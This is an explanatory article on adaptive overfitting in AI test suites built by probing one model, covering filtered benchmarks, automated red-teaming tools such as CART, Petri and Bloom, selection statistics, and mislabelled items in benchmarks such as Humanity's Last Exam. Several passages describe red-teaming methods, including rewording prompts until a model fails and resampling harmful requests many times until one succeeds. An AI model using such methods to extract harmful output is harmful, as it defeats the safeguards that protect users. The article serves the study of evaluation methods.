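# Adaptive overfitting in test suites built by probing one model

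## How a test suite is built by probing one model

A test suite for an AI model is a fixed collection of inputs, each with a rule for scoring the answer. People build many suites by querying one model repeatedly and keeping or refining the inputs that make it fail. That model can then fail far more often on the suite than in ordinary use. This is one form of adaptive overfitting, a gap between measured and true performance that arises when people choose queries, models or items after seeing earlier results.

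A team might test how a chatbot handles questions about medicines by drawing 10,000 such questions at random from the logs of real use and sending each one to the model. If the model answers 300 of them badly, the team keeps those 300, writes down what a good answer to each must contain, and publishes the collection as a benchmark. Based on the answers already recorded, the model's failure rate is 100% on the benchmark but about 3% on the questions people actually ask.

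An *item* is one test input together with the rule for scoring the answer, and a *suite* is a fixed collection of items. The *source model* is the model that the team queried while building the suite. A *new model* is any other model, or a later version of the source model, that somebody runs on the finished suite. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. The *base distribution* is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, for which we want to know the failure rate (here, questions about medicines as users ask them). The *base failure rate* is the probability that a model fails on an input drawn from the base distribution. The team could estimate it as 300/10,000 because the logged questions were a random sample, but somebody who has only the published 300 can't estimate it.

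### Fixed suites and adaptive suites

A suite is non-adaptive when its authors choose the items before any model answers them, as with a school exam, but it can still be unrepresentative. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) treats a benchmark as the part of a population that remains after the benchmark's construction rules are applied. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks in fields such as recommendation and document retrieval. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of their underlying populations, mostly through rules unrelated to any model, such as a minimum number of recorded interactions per user.

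In an adaptive suite, a model's answers determine which items are kept. The resulting set, as Li puts it, "also depends on which models voted", whereas a fixed rule would keep the same items for any model. The medicine team would have published a different benchmark if it had started with another chatbot.

### The adaptive loop

The builder starts from a seed, which may be an existing question, a topic or a short description of a situation. It queries the source model and passes the answer to the judge. If the judge records a failure, the builder keeps the item and perhaps tries variants of it. Otherwise, the builder drops the item or edits it and asks again. The queries are adaptive because what the builder tries next depends on what the judge has recorded so far. When the budget runs out, the builder freezes the kept items into a suite.

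**Filtering an existing dataset.** The medicine team used the simplest method, adversarial filtering, which removes from a dataset the items that a chosen model gets right. Only the selection of items depends on the model's answers. The queries are not adaptive, since the team could have listed all 10,000 before seeing the first answer. Some builders keep the question and replace the wrong options that a model detects too easily. Others use a panel of models and drop any question that a set number of them answer correctly. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language suite on medical safety, used filtering models from five families and notes that filtering with these models may affect their own scores.

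**People can write items with a model in the loop.** A writer composes an item, checks whether the chosen model fails it, and rewrites it until it does. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses a similar method to test grammar in 30 languages. Professional linguists wrote sentences that test features absent from English, checked one another's work, and selected the sentences that current frontier models performed worst on. The best of more than 50 models reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Burkert and colleagues state that they did not sample the sentences to match the errors people naturally make, so the 0.36 does not estimate how well a model would proofread an ordinary page.

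*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) uses an evaluator model instead of a human to write test questions. The evaluator was GPT-4 in the main experiments, and a run costs about $15. For a field such as history, the evaluator proposes five topics. The program discards any topic whose Wikipedia article has too few readers, and the evaluator writes 50 questions on each remaining topic using the relevant articles. A candidate model then answers without the articles. The program adds each topic and the candidate's accuracy to a running list, which the evaluator receives before proposing five more topics, with instructions to look for topics where accuracy is low. After eight rounds, the program picks one topic based on how difficult it is, how far it separates a larger group of models, and how much it changes their usual order. The evaluator then writes a larger set of questions on that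 topic, so AutoBencher selects whole topics rather than individual questions.

The tests became much easier when Li and colleagues removed the running list. Difficulty, which they define as the best model's error rate, fell from 0.440 to 0.257 in history and from 0.475 to 0.144 in science. The human-written science questions had a difficulty of 0.400, so without feedback from the candidate, the automated science test was easier than the one it was supposed to improve on.

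CART, a Microsoft Research system from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, steers by individual failures. A Challenger model writes each probe, a Target model answers it and a Judge model scores the answer. Every round runs through seven steps:

1. Read the past results.
2. Choose a risk category and a testing strategy.
3. Fetch a related seed case if there is one.
4. Build the probe.
5. Run it on the Target.
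6. Judge the response.
7. Save the score for the next round.

After a first sweep across the categories, CART usually chooses among them by Thompson sampling. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, the program draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, and the category with the highest draw gets the next test. The average draw is 0.75 for a category with 8 failures in 10 tests, 0.17 for one with 1 failure in 10, and 0.5 for an untested one. Tests therefore concentrate in categories where failures have already appeared, though the program still sometimes chooses categories with few tests.

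Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, adapts within a conversation. A researcher writes a seed instruction of about a paragraph. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, an auditor model then invents the user, drafts the system prompt, talks to the target, and rolls the conversation back when the target resists. A judge model scores the transcript. The seeds can also be selected through earlier testing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) advises researchers to try draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to refine the seeds after reading the transcripts.

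Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) is a borderline case. The researcher specifies one behaviour, such as sycophancy. One agent works out what the behaviour involves, another writes scenarios designed to elicit it, a third plays the user and any tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score at or above a threshold, which is 7 in the published results. Bloom is closer to a fixed suite than Petri is, because it does not choose scenarios based on where the target failed before. But the agent playing the user adapts from turn to turn, and it stops when it has elicited the behaviour or run out of turns. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri's third version and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

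Scenarios made with these tools are used in public rankings. For *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) assembled 904 scenarios using Bloom's generation stages, probing with Petri, and hand-written cases. People reviewed the machine-generated scenarios for realism, suitable difficulty and fit to the behaviour being tested. The 24 models tested passed between 42.8% and 90.0% of the scenarios, and their scores are on a public leaderboard.

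### Why builders search adaptively

Adaptive search finds more failures for the same effort. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) made an early controlled comparison in image recognition, using a search tool named AdaVision. For each of twelve broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana", the researchers retrieved 100 images from a collection of five billion in two ways. One method searched by the topic's name alone. The other also searched for images resembling those on which the model had already failed. This adaptive method found clearly more failures, and it pulled ahead once it had a few to work from. One weakness is that a single author labelled all the images, and the failure count depends on those labels.

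Gao and colleagues also had 40 people with training in machine learning look for failures in two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes each, one with the full tool and one with a non-adaptive version. Participants found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct failure-prone topics with it, compared with one without it. The non-adaptive version also lacked topic suggestions and automatic labelling, so the increase can't be attributed to the image search alone.

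To check whether these weak spots were real or due to chance, Gao and colleagues collected new images for six kinds of object. The images matched the topics that users had discovered but excluded every image the users had seen. A large classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.47% of them, compared with 1.33% of images retrieved with a plain request for a photo of the same objects. The weak spots were therefore real, but a suite made from them would still give a failure rate about 21 times as high as plain photos would.

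### Three questions asked of one score

One checked example is enough to show that a model can fail in a particular way, however the tester found it. Anthropic says of Petri that individual cases of concerning behaviour are informative whatever the summary scores are. Adaptive search is well suited to finding such cases. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding the prompts that can fail from estimating how often failures occur across responses. Models sample their answers at random, so a prompt that produced no failure in a few tries may produce one later. A search that finds no failures therefore shows only that this searcher found none with this budget.

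Estimating how often a model fails in use requires inputs drawn from the base distribution, or a known way of weighting the tested inputs back to it. A search that follows failures provides neither by default. Zhang and colleagues tested one Target, Kimi K2.6, with every combination of seven models as Challenger and Judge, for 49 runs in total. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, and most of the variation went with the choice of Challenger. Replaying the seed prompts unaltered gave rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the Judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their rates as describing what the search found, not how often failures occur in deployment. Bloom was built for measurement but has the same problem, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they generally do not know how prevalent a behaviour is in the models they test.

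An arbitrary mix of test items can still allow a fair comparison between two models if the mix is equally arbitrary for both. Anthropic, for example, treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly in relative terms, because the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit a given behaviour. A suite built from one model's failures does not meet this condition. Suppose the medicine team's model, A, and a rival, B, each fail 300 of the 10,000 logged questions, a base failure rate of 3%, and that both fail 120 of the same questions. On the suite made from A's failures, A has failed all 300 questions and B fails 120. If the team had started with B, the scores would be reversed.

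### Two directions of adaptive overfitting

In the older and better-known kind of adaptive overfitting, the data is fixed and people choose among models. For example, a research group tries a hundred versions of a classifier on the same test images and publishes the version that scored best. Part of that score is luck with those particular images, so the published accuracy tends to be too high. When people build a suite by probing one model, they choose the test items instead. The published failure rate then overestimates the base failure rate, which makes the model look worse than it is.

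The theory of how many adaptive queries a test set can safely answer was developed for fixed datasets, and it does not automatically apply to test suites built by probing a model. A fixed dataset has a limited number of examples, and repeated use gradually reveals information about them. Testers can run a model on as many new inputs as their budget allows, so a team that has finished its search can still draw new questions at random from the logs and count the failures.

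## Why selecting failures inflates the measured failure rate

The chatbot's failure rate on the medicine team's benchmark is 100% only if the team counts the answers it has already collected. If the team sends the same 300 questions to the chatbot again, some will get good answers because models sample their answers at random. The failure rate will then fall below 100%, but it will probably stay far above the chatbot's 3% failure rate in ordinary use.

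### The failure rate on a rerun

Each item *i* has a failure probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that the source model fails it on any one try. The base failure rate, E[*p*], is the average of these probabilities over the base distribution.

Now run every item once and keep the ones that fail. An item with failure probability *p* has a chance *p* of getting into the suite. If separate tries are independent, its chance of getting in and then failing again is *p*². The expected failure rate when the source model reruns the suite is therefore

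E[*p*²] / E[*p*].

Since E[*p*²] equals E[*p*]² plus the variance of *p*, the same quantity can be written as

E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*].

A variance is never negative, so the rerun rate is at least as high as the base rate. The two are equal only if every item has the same failure probability. Train passengers overestimate crowding for the same reason, since more of them ride the full trains.

Take a pool of 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the base distribution, with three levels of difficulty:

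| Failure probability | Prompts in the pool | Expected to fail the first run | Expected to fail both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 900 | 180 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| All | 10,000 | 360 | 117.9 |

The base failure rate is 360/10,000, or 3.6%. A suite made from the 360 failures has a 100% failure rate when it is selected. On a rerun, the model fails about 118 of the 360, or 33%, which is still nine times the base rate. Prompts with a failure probability of 0.9 make up 1% of the pool but 25% of the suite.

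### Luck and concentration

The drop from 100% to 33% comes from luck. The model usually passes the 9,000 easy prompts, but it failed 90 of them in the first run, and it will fail only about one of those 90 again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people select things for an extreme result and measure them again, the second result tends to be less extreme.

The remaining gap, between 33% and the base rate of 3.6%, exists because hard prompts are more common in the suite than in the pool. Rerunning the suite would give about 33% each time. Estimating the base rate requires fresh random inputs or a record of how likely each item was to be selected.

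Regression to the mean is easily mistaken for an improvement. If the team edits the chatbot's instructions between the two runs, the failure rate will fall from 100% to about 33% even if the edit does nothing. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in systems of several AI agents that carry out tasks on the web. They ran 200 tasks on each of three systems, got 536 failures in 600 runs, and tried to repair them with up to three attempts each. Asking the system to find the mistakes in its failed answer repaired 4.29% of the failures, bringing in a separate critic repaired 3.73%, and starting the task over with no information about what had gone wrong repaired 6.90%.

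More than nine in ten of those failures persisted through three fresh attempts, so few were bad luck. The successes were much less stable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. All runs used temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's word choice. Selecting successes lowers the measured failure rate, just as selecting failures raises it. A suite made from these 54 successes would have a failure rate of 0% at first and 52% on a rerun.

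The spread of failure probabilities determines how much of the gap comes from luck and how much from concentration. If all 10,000 prompts had the same 0.036 probability of failure, the rerun rate would be 3.6% and the whole gap would be luck. If 360 prompts always failed and the rest never did, the rerun rate would be 100% and the whole gap would be concentration.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes a maths problem a model has solved and rewrites it, keeping the correct answer the same, until the model gets it wrong. For two small models and two sets of problems, Hou and colleagues then gave each successful rewrite to the same model five more times. The failure rate fell from 100% at selection to between 46% and 59% on the retests. They take this as proof that the weaknesses are reproducible, which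 is fair, but around half of the original failure rate didn't reproduce. Some of the drop may come from a change in temperature, which was 0 in the main search and 0.6 in the retests.

Keeping only the items that fail twice removes most of the chance failures, but it moves the measured failure rate further from the base rate. In the 10,000-prompt example, this leaves about 118 items, and the model would fail 68% of them on a third run. The suite becomes less like ordinary use, because 69% of the remaining items come from the hardest 1% of the pool. Checking that failures reproduce is still good practice for a list of bugs.

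Rerunning a test with identical wording also leaves some of the inflation in place. A builder who tries several phrasings of a question and keeps the one that fails has selected wording that happens to make the model fail, and the model will keep failing on that exact text. In three comparisons, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording prompts moved scores about 11, 16 and 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompts. A rerun therefore needs new wording to measure how often the model fails the question rather than one phrasing of it.

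### Concentration without luck

Some builders remove the luck by testing only on new problems. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), researchers screened families of engineering problems with one model, Claude Sonnet 5. They kept a family if the model missed at least two of three trial problems at a 1% tolerance and at least one at 5%. They then generated new problems from these families and used only those for the evaluation, so no problem was included because a model had failed it. The researchers note, however, that new draws "do not undo the model-informed choice of families", and they limit their results to the five families tested.

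The remaining effect can be large. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), a search chose rewritten prompts by their predicted risk, and the researchers looked at the model's answers only after freezing the selection. The model failed 20.0% of the prompts the search had settled on and 2.5% of a low-risk comparison group. Because no prompt was selected for its own answer, regression to the mean can't explain the eightfold difference. The researchers say their totals don't estimate how often rewritten prompts fail in general, because they deliberately took prompts from both ends of the risk scale.

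For the grammar benchmark M-GATE, the researchers reported including 9% of the candidate sentences that fooled none of five models, 33% of those that fooled one, and 95% of those that fooled four or five. They also assembled 541 sentences with typical errors, without selecting them for difficulty. Comparing the two sets, they conclude that the near-chance scores on the benchmark reflect its unusually hard sentences, and that models can detect grammatical errors in general.

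Tests can also concentrate on a model's weak areas when the builder keeps every result. CART counts every probe in its failure rate, including the ones the model passes, but it favours categories where it has already found failures. Zhang and colleagues found that, because of this, the category of malicious tool registration took up the largest share of the budget in tests of tool-using agents. If a model fails 1% of the time on one topic and 30% on another, and the two topics are equally common, its base failure rate is 15.5%. A search that puts 90% of its tests into the weaker topic will report 27.1%, even though it measured the failure rate on each topic correctly.

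OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for the same model on selected and unselected conversations. OpenAI built one test set around real conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and GPT-5.5 produced disallowed output in 17.8% of the harassment cases. OpenAI also took a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, had GPT-5.5 regenerate the last reply, and estimated that about 0.056% of replies would be marked as potentially breaking the harassment policy. The first figure is more than 300 times the second.

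Much of that ratio probably comes from topic, since the conversations in a harassment test all involve harassment and most ordinary conversations don't. The ratio therefore doesn't isolate the effect of selecting failures, but it gives an idea of how wrong a reader would be to take 17.8% as a rate for everyday use, which OpenAI warns against. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again reported results on challenging requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

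### More search, higher score

So far the model has had one try at each prompt before selection. Many builders allow more. If a prompt has failure probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model handles a prompt correctly 49 times out of 50 (*p* = 0.02), a builder who tries the prompt 50 times (*k* = 50) has about a 64% chance of recording at least one failure.

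Here is what happens to the same 10,000 prompts if the builder counts a prompt as failed after any failure:

| Tries per prompt | Prompts with at least one failure | Failure rate if those prompts run once more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 15% |
| 50 | 45.5% | 7% |

The reported failure rate rises from 3.6% to 45.5% although the model is the same in every row. The rerun failure rate in the last column falls because extra tries mostly add prompts that rarely fail. With enough tries, every prompt in the original pool would qualify, and the suite's rerun rate would be the pool's 3.6%. A suite with a failure rate of 100% at selection and 7% on a rerun is therefore mostly the result of repeated tries.

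Rewriting the prompt between tries can also help a search find failures, because each version has its own failure probability and a builder who learns from earlier answers can move towards versions where that probability is higher. When Hou and colleagues let their program rewrite each problem up to 15 times, Llama 3 8B failed 64% of the problems it had first solved. With up to 50 rewrites, it failed 88%. For Gemma 2 2B, the larger budget raised the figure from 78% to 97%. Neither model changed, so both figures for each model are correct, but they measure failure under different search budgets.

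They also asked the original questions as many times as the search had asked its rewrites, to see how many failures repetition alone would produce. Two models that had first solved these questions now failed between 39% and 78% of them at least once, depending on the model and the problem set. With rewriting, the range was 62% to 94%. Rewriting evidently found more failures, but it is hard to say how many more, because the repeated questions ran at a higher temperature than the rewrites. Without this comparison, a search can get credit for failures that repeating the questions would also have found.

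### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through this problem for red-teaming, where researchers usually report an attack success rate. This is usually the share of harmful requests for which the tester got a harmful answer, although the name suggests the share of attacks that work. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow per request.

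Chouldechova and colleagues treat the reported number as an estimate of some underlying quantity, in the way that a clinical trial's survival rate is an estimate for a wider group of patients. To define that quantity, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the requests come from, and the conditions of the test, including how many attempts the tester gets. They then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of two rates meaningful:

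- **Conceptual coherence:** the two underlying quantities are ones that it makes sense to compare. A trial that set two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one would fail here, however many patients it had.
- **Measurement validity:** each reported rate is an accurate measurement of its quantity. The requests have to represent the stated distribution, and the judge has to apply the stated definition of success (judges' errors are the subject of the next section).

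A suite of selected failures doesn't meet the second condition if readers treat its score as a base failure rate, because the items don't represent the base distribution. A report doesn't meet the first condition if it compares a model that testers searched at length for failures with one that answered each item once.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of this kind in a well-known earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and picking the most harmful one, while the 31% came from a single response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

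To see how much the number of tries mattered, they repeated part of that study on Llama 2 13B Chat. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting, and the settings varied in how much randomness they allowed. The single-try success rate stayed at roughly 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as randomness increased. For this model, combining a more random setting with many tries produced most of the apparent effect that the earlier study had attributed to certain settings making the model more vulnerable.

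The share of requests that succeed at least once in 49 tries can rise while the single-try rate stays the same. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. If the model instead complies with each request 20% of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, which is often enough to produce a recorded success in 49 tries.

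The result didn't hold as well for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, where the single-try rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the setting itself contributed to the effect. The researchers also sent that model 160 unmodified requests from another published study, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 specialised methods in that study had reached 88% with a similar number of tries. The two figures come from different judges and aren't strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that the specialised method was far better than repeating the request.

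The many-tries rate is still a useful measure. A person who wants a harmful answer and can try 50 times cares about the chance of at least one success, and a developer who worries about that person should measure it. An ordinary user who asks once faces the single-try rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparisons between topics. A model may fail more requests about hate speech than about crime because the test's requests about hate speech are harder. They compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. When an adaptive search builds the test, the difficulty of each topic's requests also depends on how long the search spent on that topic.

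### When the aim is only to show that failures are possible

Selecting failures introduces no bias if the suite's builder only claims that the model can fail in these ways, because each of the 360 prompts did make it fail. Even the 90 easy prompts that got in by luck are real examples of failure, and a failure that happens once in 100 tries will happen many times a day in a product with millions of users. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism.

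Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the difference between the two kinds of claim, using the question of whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If a testing method has a 1% false alarm probability, a failure that the testers reproduce favours "capable" by a factor of 100. When the output is rare, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model is incapable, because a capable model would usually pass too.

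A single failure is compatible with very different failure rates. Suppose a model produces one harmful output in 520 independent tries. By Kaur's formulas, this favours a harm rate of 0.1% over one of 0.05% by a factor of only 1.5. It favours a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of almost 7, since at 1% we would expect about five failures, not one. To learn anything about the rate, we need to know how many tries there were and where the inputs came from, and a list of failures includes neither.

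The objection therefore no longer holds once the builder uses a percentage from the suite to describe how often the model fails. Kaur notes that a measured harm rate depends on the search procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of threat considered and the sampling, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur's example is a search that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely with the safe model as with the unsafe one. If the search would succeed 90% of the time against either model, neither finding a failure nor finding nothing is evidence about which model was tested.

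## How selection collects mislabelled and invalid test items

The last section treated every recorded failure as a real one. But a judge scores answers against a reference answer or a written rule, and if that standard is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of expert-level questions. The task is to find the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, but the reference answer is −√2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2, and got no credit.

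Other items have no right answer. A question in the benchmark PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron was in flight and lists three possible durations, but gives no distance or timing data. The model replied that the question couldn't be answered, which also counted as a failure. A builder who collects the model's failures would keep both questions.

### The share of faulty items after selection

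Let *e* be the share of faulty items before selection and *p* the source model's failure rate on sound items. Assume that the judge records a failure on every faulty item. Faulty items then contribute *e* to the overall failure rate, sound items contribute (1 − *e*)*p*, and the share of faulty items among the failures is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*).

For 10,000 items of which 2% are faulty, this gives:

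| Failure rate on sound items | Real failures | Faulty items | Faulty share of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
| 5% | 490 | 200 | 29% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The number of faulty items is the same in every row, but real failures get rarer as the model improves, so a larger share of the suite is faulty. If the builder keeps a question only when several models all fail it, *p* is the chance that they all fail, which is usually lower than any one model's failure rate, so the faulty share is even higher.

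An error rate of 2% is realistic even for exams written for students. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and checked by hand every question that at most one model answered correctly. Two of those questions had wrong answer keys, which is 2.7% of the 73. This is a minimum, because the check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models happened to match. The other checked questions were hard, needed an image, or referred to another question.

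Rerunning the suite doesn't remove faulty items, since a wrong reference answer is still wrong the next time. If 2% of the 10,000 prompts in the last section's example were faulty, they would make up 36% of the items that failed once and 63% of those that failed twice. A builder who keeps only reproducible failures removes items the model failed by chance, which raises the share of faulty items.

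### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that admitted questions only if frontier models failed them. The later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and that the models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to expert reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates and then published 2,500. The best submissions won prizes of up to $5,000 per question. If a model got the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices.

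About 19% of the attempts passed the filter. If 3% of attempts had been faulty and the models had failed all of those, faulty questions would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 that went to human review. Human review was the main protection against this, but Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to check a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with one of its agents and outside experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the audit found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the rule that the exam could include only questions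 the models got wrong.

The exam's makers had already expected some errors, and Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, had offered a bounty for reports of major ones. In reply to the criticism, Phan and colleagues reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

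Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had mistakes only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score. On the text-only questions, correction raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33.4% to 43.3% overall, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on those whose wording or answer had changed. For most of the models, the overall gain was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had faults that could affect scores.

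The seven models in their results table got credit on 8% to 20% of these questions before correction, so the formula's assumption that models always fail faulty items is a little too strong. But even if models passed 20% of them, the 67% in the table above would fall only to 62%.

### The re-grading of six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published a larger test of how many recorded failures are real. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks, looking only at text-only questions with a definite final answer. They put each failure into one of three classes:

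- **Benchmark error:** the question or its reference answer is defective.
- **Grader error:** both are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Model error:** both are sound and the model's answer is wrong.

For four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, in some cases on all five attempts. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, which consist of advanced questions written by experts, specialists reviewed every question they took on, regardless of how the model had answered. The scores below are GPT-5.6-Sol's averages over four attempts, except the published CritPt score of 32.3%, which averages five.

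| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 98 failed, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failed, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
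| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

Across the first four benchmarks, 238 of the 250 failures (95%) were caused by errors in the benchmark or the grader. A suite made from GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on the physics part of HLE would contain 98 questions, of which eight show the model getting physics wrong, and a suite made from its failures on PRISM-Physics would contain no such questions.

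HLE had already selected questions that models failed, which may be why so many of its physics questions were defective (at least 86 of 202, or 43%). The other five benchmarks show that a high error rate doesn't require this kind of filter. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams, and Ansari and colleagues mention no such filter for CMT-Benchmark or CritPt. These benchmarks already contained faulty items, and selecting the failed questions increased the proportion of them.

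For the first four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues corrected the scores by removing the defective questions. Removing 86 questions on which a model scored zero would lift 47.3% to about 82%, so the reliability of the rise on HLE depends on whether the reviewers judged those 86 correctly. They reviewed only failures, so any mistake they made in a model's favour raised its score, and defective questions that the model had passed stayed in.

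The CMT-Benchmark result is stronger evidence because the experts repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. For CritPt, most of the rise came from the grading. The official reference answers aren't public, so the reviewers worked out their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against these answers on the 56 questions in their original wording.

Programming benchmarks have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a model's code works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct code. At least 16% of the whole benchmark was therefore defective when the best model was failing 19.1% of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in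 another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

### Automated loops can create faulty items

A filter can only keep faulty items already in the pool, but a program that rewrites items until the model fails can also create new ones. Removing a condition the solution depends on will produce a failure, and so will adding one that contradicts the rest. If the program's only feedback is whether the judge recorded a failure, it receives the same reward for an unanswerable question as for one that exposes a real weakness.

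The program can also find inputs on which the judge makes mistakes. PHYBench's grader compares the form of two mathematical expressions, and it gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal. A program that used this grader to choose questions could raise its failure count by favouring those whose answers can be written in many ways, but the added failures would not be evidence about the model's physics.

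Even an accurate judge can produce false failures in a long search. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, independently for each rewrite, and the model always answers correctly. A program that tries 50 rewrites of one question still has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 40%, of recording at least one failure. A program that learns from its results will record false failures more often, because it can return to the kind of wording that confused the judge before. Language-model judges may also make errors that a search can exploit, since changing the Judge in CART changed the failure rate on the same seed prompts.

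The evidence on how often automated editing breaks items is less direct. *VeRA* (2026) describes a program that generates new versions of maths problems together with their answers. Experts audited 220 plain variants and found all of them sound. Of 2,299 variants that the program made harder, 1,733 passed the first audit. About a quarter had some fault, and repairs saved 454 of those. This fault rate applies to edits that add difficulty, and doesn't measure how often a search learns to exploit its judge. The next section covers a related audit of edited prompts meant to provoke hallucinations.

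### Hard items and wrong items

The estimates for HLE range from the makers' 15.4% to the 43% that Ansari and colleagues found in physics. The difference comes partly from subject matter and partly from the standard for calling a question faulty. Phan and colleagues reasonably argue that experts often disagree at the limits of their fields, as physicians do about complex cases, so an expert's objection doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. A benchmark that dropped every disputed question would lose many of its hardest ones. Selecting questions that models fail would also favour disputed questions, even if every answer were right (a later section covers evidence that filtering keeps items on which annotators disagree).

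FutureHouse, for example, objected to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson. Chemists have made only a handful of atoms of it and predict that it would be a solid. Somebody could defend the answer by citing oganesson's place in the periodic table, but a model that names another gas hasn't shown ignorance of chemistry.

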